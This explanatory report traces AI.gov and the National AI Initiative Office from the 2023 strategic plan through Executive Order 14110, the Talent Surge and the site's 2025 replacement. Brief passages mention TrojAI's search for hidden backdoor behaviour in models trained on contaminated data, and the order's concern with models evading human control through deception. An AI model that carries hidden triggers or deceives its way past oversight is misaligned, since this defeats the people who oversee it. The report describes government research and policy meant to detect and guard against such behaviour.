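None of the plan's metrics has a starting figure, a target or a date. They count money, people and facilities, and none directly measures progress on safety, ethics or international collaboration. An agency could improve every number it controls while doing nothing under Strategies 3, 4 and 9. Three of the nine also depended on the NAIRR, which did not yet exist. The plan therefore formally meets the Act's requirement for metrics, but nobody could use them to judge whether the government had succeeded.

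The plan also does not commit any money. Under the Act, the yearly budget proposal is a separate task, and Congress decides what to fund. The plan refers to the president's 2023 budget request and to a memorandum in which OMB and OSTP told agencies to prioritize trustworthy AI, among other technologies, in their 2024 research budgets. That memorandum probably gave the White House more influence over spending than the plan did.

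The document left regulation to other publications, naming NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House list of five protections that people should have when they deal with automated systems.

They were more generous to the Office, writing that it "implements a comprehensive approach to AI-related risks and opportunities". This description, like the January 2021 announcement, goes well beyond the four duties in the Act.

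The Act also required the committee of agency officials to consider the advice of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The panel published its first-year report in May 2023, the same month as the plan, so the report is very unlikely to have shaped it. The plan's description of how it was prepared mentions the public comments of 2022 but not the Advisory Committee.

### What agencies reported by July 2024

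A working group of agency officials produced the progress report fourteen months after the plan. It is a self-assessment, arranged by strategy and then by agency, and it leaves out classified work. It marks which of 21 agencies and departmental branches made "some level of effort" on each strategy. Eighteen had done so on long-term research. Safety and security tied with standards and benchmarks for the fewest, at eleven each. A mark could stand for one workshop or a large programme.

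Some of the safety work produced results. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a system that warns landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway. The system had no false alarms and no misses in eight flights, which is encouraging but far too few flights to show how often it would fail in routine use. Another DARPA programme built a detector for manipulated video with an average precision of nearly 90%, so roughly one in ten of its alarms was false.

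Other entries describe new institutions and funding. NIST had set up the US AI Safety Institute and a consortium of more than 200 members to develop ways of measuring AI safety. The NSF was running the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme required researchers to back any claim that a system meets a safety specification with rigorous evidence, such as a mathematical proof.

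That programme is probably the closest match to the plan's paragraph on long-term risk. The safety chapter does not mention any project on artificial general intelligence or self-modifying AI.

The Department of Veterans Affairs tried adding an AI module to its existing review of research proposals. A September 2023 study, relevant to the idea of review boards for AI research, found that the module successfully identified proposals with too few safeguards.

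It is unclear how much of this the plan caused, because the progress report covers 2020 to 2024 and most of that period came before the plan. Some of the work is older still. The 2024 report lists TrojAI, which looks for hidden behaviour in models trained on contaminated data, and GARD, which develops defences against attacks on models. The 2019 plan had already listed both as new programmes, announced in December 2018 and February 2019. The National Science and Technology Council itself pointed to the "noteworthy continuity" of federal strategy across administrations. It is quite possible that agencies would have done much the same research without the 2023 update, and that they only sorted it under the nine headings afterwards.

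The report has government-wide figures for only two of the nine metrics, spending on AI research and the number of testbeds. It charts spending from fiscal year 2018 to 2024 and describes it as growing at an unprecedented rate. There were 42 testbeds, just two more than when the Office opened its AI Researchers Portal in December 2021.

### The National AI Research Resource

In January 2023, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force published its final report, which included a roadmap for building the resource. The National AI R&D Strategic Plan, updated in May 2023, covers the proposal under Strategy 5.

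The document noted the same shortage that Parker had described in 2022, and added that many researchers were leaving universities for companies with more computing power and data. It warned that this would also skew research, since a small group would decide which questions to study.

The task force's design would connect researchers to computing, data, testbeds and training. The computing would come from both publicly and commercially run machines, some dedicated to the NAIRR and some shared with other users. These would include ordinary processors and the graphics processors that modern AI depends on. According to the plan, those who lacked access to such resources included researchers and students at smaller universities, minority-serving institutions, community colleges and secondary schools, as well as start-ups and small businesses.

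In January 2024, under Executive Order 14110, the NSF and its partners launched a pilot with four parts called NAIRR Open, Secure, Classroom and Software. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy led the Secure part, for research on sensitive data. Other agencies also contributed, including the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which supplied 22 years of tropical cyclone data.

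Users of the pilot could ask for patent data contributed by the Patent and Trademark Office to be placed on the machines they were already using, whereas the portal would have given them a link. For a researcher with a slow connection and little storage, that difference could decide whether a project was possible.

The National Science and Technology Council described the pilot as "a first step" towards the full resource. Its report came out six months after the launch and has no figures for the pilot's users, datasets or funding, although the plan had set all three as metrics.

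## The site after Executive Order 14110, and its replacement

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and the White House unveiled a redesigned AI.gov to go with it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and opens with eight principles. They cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad.

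Most of the rest of the order is instructions to agencies. GAO counted over 100 requirements. For example, NIST had to write guidelines for red teaming, the Department of Labor had to ask the public how to identify technical occupations with worker shortages, and OMB had to make federal AI contracts follow OMB's AI policy.

The order also required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government on their training and safety tests. It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) that were good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

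### The redesign of October 2023

AI.gov was four years old when VentureBeat reported the launch of "a new website". The Office's own site had been there since May 2021, when the White House announced it as "the new AI.gov". VentureBeat also wrote, incorrectly, that Biden had established the National AI Initiative by an executive order in October 2023. Congress had established it almost three years earlier, in the National AI Initiative Act.

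The second mistake was easy to make because the redesigned site had little about the Act or the Office. The menu on a January 2025 copy of one page, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), lists the site's nine main pages, which covered the administration's actions, government use of AI, research and teaching, immigration, public comments, jobs, the AI use case inventories, the advisory committee, and "AI Aspirations". The last page accompanied a June 2024 event where cabinet members and legislators discussed what AI could do for the country, according to the White House's *Readout at AI Aspirations* (2024).

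None of the nine pages was about the Office, although the 2021 site had explained what the Office was. The advisory committee's page named it as a recipient of the committee's advice, but the surviving copies of the pages on administration actions, government use, jobs and public comments do not mention it. Officials had turned the Office's site back into something closer to the 2019 site, which showcased a president's policy.

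The advisory committee's page probably had the most original material. It listed 22 meetings between May 2022 and September 2024, and linked to recommendations on subjects from AI literacy to police use of AI. The committee also issued a statement on AI and existential risk in October 2023. Its members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation.

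### The page on administration actions

The page *Administration Actions on AI* had eight entries:

- Executive Order 14110, which directed agencies' work on AI across the government;
- a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security work;
- the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights;
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with later additions on generative AI and, from the State Department, on human rights;
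- voluntary commitments by fifteen AI companies to develop AI safely, by 28 health care providers and payers to use it responsibly, and by AI companies to reduce image-based sexual abuse;
- OMB's policy on how agencies govern and use AI;
- the National AI R&D Strategic Plan;
- the pilot of the National AI Research Resource.

Biden issued the national security memorandum in October 2024, so this version of the page dates from late that month or after.

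Only the order, the memorandum and OMB's policy imposed duties, mainly on federal agencies. A later president could undo all three. Of the other five, the pilot was a service and the rest were voluntary or advisory. The page described the company commitments as voluntary but did not otherwise distinguish binding rules from advice.

### Government use of AI and public comments

An unofficial mirror from September 2024 preserves the page *Government Use of AI*, which was mostly about OMB's policy. From 2 November to 5 December 2023, OMB took public comments on a draft, and it issued the final version on 28 March 2024. According to the page, the final policy incorporated many of the suggestions, but it gives no examples of them.

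The site also named the chief AI officers of 24 large agencies and 33 other bodies, from the Federal Reserve to the Peace Corps. These officials promote AI in their agencies and manage its risks. Four of the 24 were serving in an acting capacity. The list was more useful than most of the site because a journalist could quickly find out who was responsible for AI at, for example, the Department of Labor.

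The same mirror has a related page, *The Government is Using AI to Better Serve the Public*, with three examples. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration used AI to study unusually hot areas of cities, Veterans Affairs used it to sort veterans' comments by topic, and the patent office used it to find earlier inventions. These uses are fairly harmless, but Veterans Affairs had many others that affected people's rights or safety, and visitors had to go to the inventories to learn about them. The page was still marked "Current as of September 1, 2023" a year later.

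The page *Make Your Voice Heard* partly answered EPIC's 2019 complaint about the lack of public input. It listed 14 requests for comments that agencies had issued since 2021, five of them with deadlines in June or July 2024. NIST, for example, asked about the risks of generative AI, and the Department of Commerce asked about a draft rule that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained the most powerful models. According to the page, public comments from 2023 had informed the executive order. The agencies would presumably have run these consultations without AI.gov, but the page made them easier to find.

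### The hiring page

Fortune (2024) found that AI.gov was "primarily dedicated to recruiting". The order had started the AI Talent Surge, a drive to hire AI specialists into the government. The site's page *Join the National AI Talent Surge* advertised jobs using AI to improve government services, writing and enforcing rules on AI, and supporting AI research.

Nobody could apply through the page itself. It sent professionals to seven places:

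- USAJOBS, the general board for federal jobs;
- the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the AI Corps of the Department of Homeland Security;
- the US Digital Service, whose senior technologists improve public services;
- the Presidential Innovation Fellows, who advise an agency for a year;
- xD, a Census Bureau team with fellowships of up to four years;
- the US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers, which leads to a permanent job.

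In the surviving copy, applications to the last three were closed. The programme for recent graduates was closed until the following year, so USAJOBS would probably have been their best option. The page offered students a Defense Department scholarship with a guaranteed job afterwards, and internships at the National Library of Medicine.

Another page explained immigration routes for foreign specialists, according to Verdict's *US government issues call for AI talent*. Officials wanted more than programmers. The US Digital Service argued in *A call to service for AI talent in the federal government* that regulators needed technical experts working with them, for instance to check that hiring software was not biased.

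### The hiring figures

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, which officials sent to Biden on 26 April 2024, gives the first results. In the month after the order, AI-related job applications to the government's technology hiring programmes rose by an average of 288%. By 31 March, agencies had hired over 150 people directly, and the programmes had hired another 22.

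| Route | Rise in AI applicants | Hired, 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies' own hiring | about 200% | over 150 | not given |

*Source: AI and Tech Talent Task Force.*

The percentages are less impressive than they look. The US Digital Service had 507 applicants with AI or related skills. If its 2,325% rise refers to them, it had only about 21 in the earlier period. The 288% is also hard to interpret. A simple average of the three programmes would be 1,035%, so the officials must have weighted the figures or used another method, but they did not explain which.

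The task force counted hires in "AI and AI-enabling roles", a category that includes lawyers, economists, product managers and recruiters as well as people usually thought of as AI experts. The agencies reported their own numbers, and the totals leave out the Defense Department, which planned to hire over 2,500 people for such roles by the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

More importantly, these figures cannot show what effect the web page had. The White House launched the redesigned site on the day of the order, so anyone who applied in November 2023 might have been responding to the page, to news of the order or to a call from a recruiter. Officials also approached candidates personally, and the government's personnel office let agencies skip the usual ranking of candidates for AI jobs. About 30% of the advertisements for AI and related roles used this or a similar shortcut.

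The task force also credited a job fair in the autumn of 2023 with over a hundred hires, though not necessarily all in AI. Government Executive (2024) reported that nearly 4,700 people had attended at least one of four fairs by July 2024, and quoted an organiser who said that keen applicants "don't know how to navigate government hiring". A page that gathers seven routes in one place could well help such people. To measure that help, officials would have needed to ask applicants how they had heard of the job, and the task force published no such numbers. It also did not report how many AI specialists agencies normally hired in five months.

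In June 2024, Deirdre Mulligan, a senior technology official at OSTP, wrote in *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem* that the government was "hiring hundreds of AI professionals," a figure too vague to update the count.

Agencies wanted far more people than they had found. They planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025, and told the task force they needed another 350 beyond those. The task force also surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies. Over half thought their organisations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI, according to AGORA's copy of the report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). About half lacked access to the data, software or computing power needed to build or test AI.

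### From revocation to the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to write an AI action plan and to revise OMB's policy on agencies' use of AI. OMB replaced the policy that April but kept the role of chief AI officer.

The website seems to have briefly outlasted the order. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists the advisory committee's documents with links to Internet Archive copies, all timestamped to the same second on 21 January. This usually happens when someone copies links from a single archived page, so the committee's page was probably still online the day after Trump took office.

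It is unclear when the Biden-era site came down. On 19 June 2025 an automated check, OpenAdminTools' *AI.GOV Revisión del sitio web*, found a page titled "The White House" at AI.gov. Its description listed Trump's general priorities, such as lower costs and secure borders, and did not mention AI. This suggests that visitors saw the general White House page, or at least a placeholder from the same web team. The check recorded only the page's title, description and technical details, so it does not show which.

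That month the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software and other services for agencies, accidentally revealed different plans for the address by posting the code of an unfinished AI.gov on a public website. The apparent launch date was 4 July. According to Mintz's *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan*, the site was to have a chatbot, a way to connect agencies' systems to private companies' AI models, and a tool called CONSOLE for analysing how agencies used AI. The code later disappeared from public view.

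The law firm Mintz took this for an early look at the administration's AI Action Plan, which was probably wrong or only partly right. The plan, which the White House issued on 23 July 2025, is a policy document, whereas GSA had been building software for civil servants. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, GSA has since given agencies a service called USAi. The exposed tools may have become part of it.

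AI.gov instead became the site of the plan. In June 2026, its home page, *AI Action Plan*, described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The Biden-era site had promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". The new page listed the plan's three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

Below them is a list of nine executive orders, all by Trump. One revoked Biden's order, and two are from Trump's first term, including the 2020 order that began the AI use case inventories. The newest entries were eleven months old by then. The page does not mention the National AI Initiative Act or the Office.

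The wording may have changed since. GovCIO's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The Talent Surge ended too. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *National AI Talent Surge* marks the hiring page as inactive. In 2025 the administration fired many government technologists. It later started its own recruitment programme, the U.S. Tech Force, in which companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir lend employees to the government for limited terms. Michael Kratsios, by then the director of OSTP, called the firings and the new hiring "separate issues", according to Government Executive (2026).

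### Where the old pages survive

Some people had expected the site to disappear. A week before the inauguration, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), a civil liberties group, published copies of over 250 federal documents and web pages on AI and privacy, including nearly thirty from the advisory committee. The group warned there was "no guarantee" the originals would stay accessible under Trump.

The National Archives keeps the official files of Biden's White House websites and hosts a frozen public copy of the main one, according to the Biden Library's *Archived Websites*. That copy includes the press releases about AI.gov, but the library's description does not mention AI.gov. The Internet Archive is probably the best place to look for the site's own pages. AGORA has the text of the April 2024 hiring report, with a warning that the copy may lack tables and footnotes. The table of hires is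 missing.

### The Office since 2025

The revocation of Biden's order did not abolish the Office, because the Act requires OSTP to have one. That requirement was still in force in the U.S. Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk, an unofficial guide to the law.

It is harder to establish whether anyone works at the National AI Initiative Office. In September 2025 GAO listed it among ten bodies with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI, but described only its legal duties and its place within OSTP. GAO gave no director's name, staff numbers or recent work, and OSTP officials declined to meet the auditors.

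In written comments, OSTP pointed out that another body on GAO's lists, a council on the American workforce, no longer existed, and GAO added a note to that effect. GAO added no such note about the National AI Initiative Office, so OSTP probably still regarded it as existing on paper, though it could have had no staff.

Other signs are discouraging. In its 2026 list of the people in charge of AI at federal agencies, GovCIO named Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, for the White House. Trump had chosen him to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The advisory committee that the Office must support also lost most of its members, unless the commerce secretary reappointed or replaced them. According to the committee's page, the terms of all but four ended in April 2025.

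Congress still treats the Act as current law. In January 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) was preparing to consider a bill to reauthorise it. On 25 June the committee advanced a bill that would amend the Act to create a new centre for AI research and evaluation, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors.
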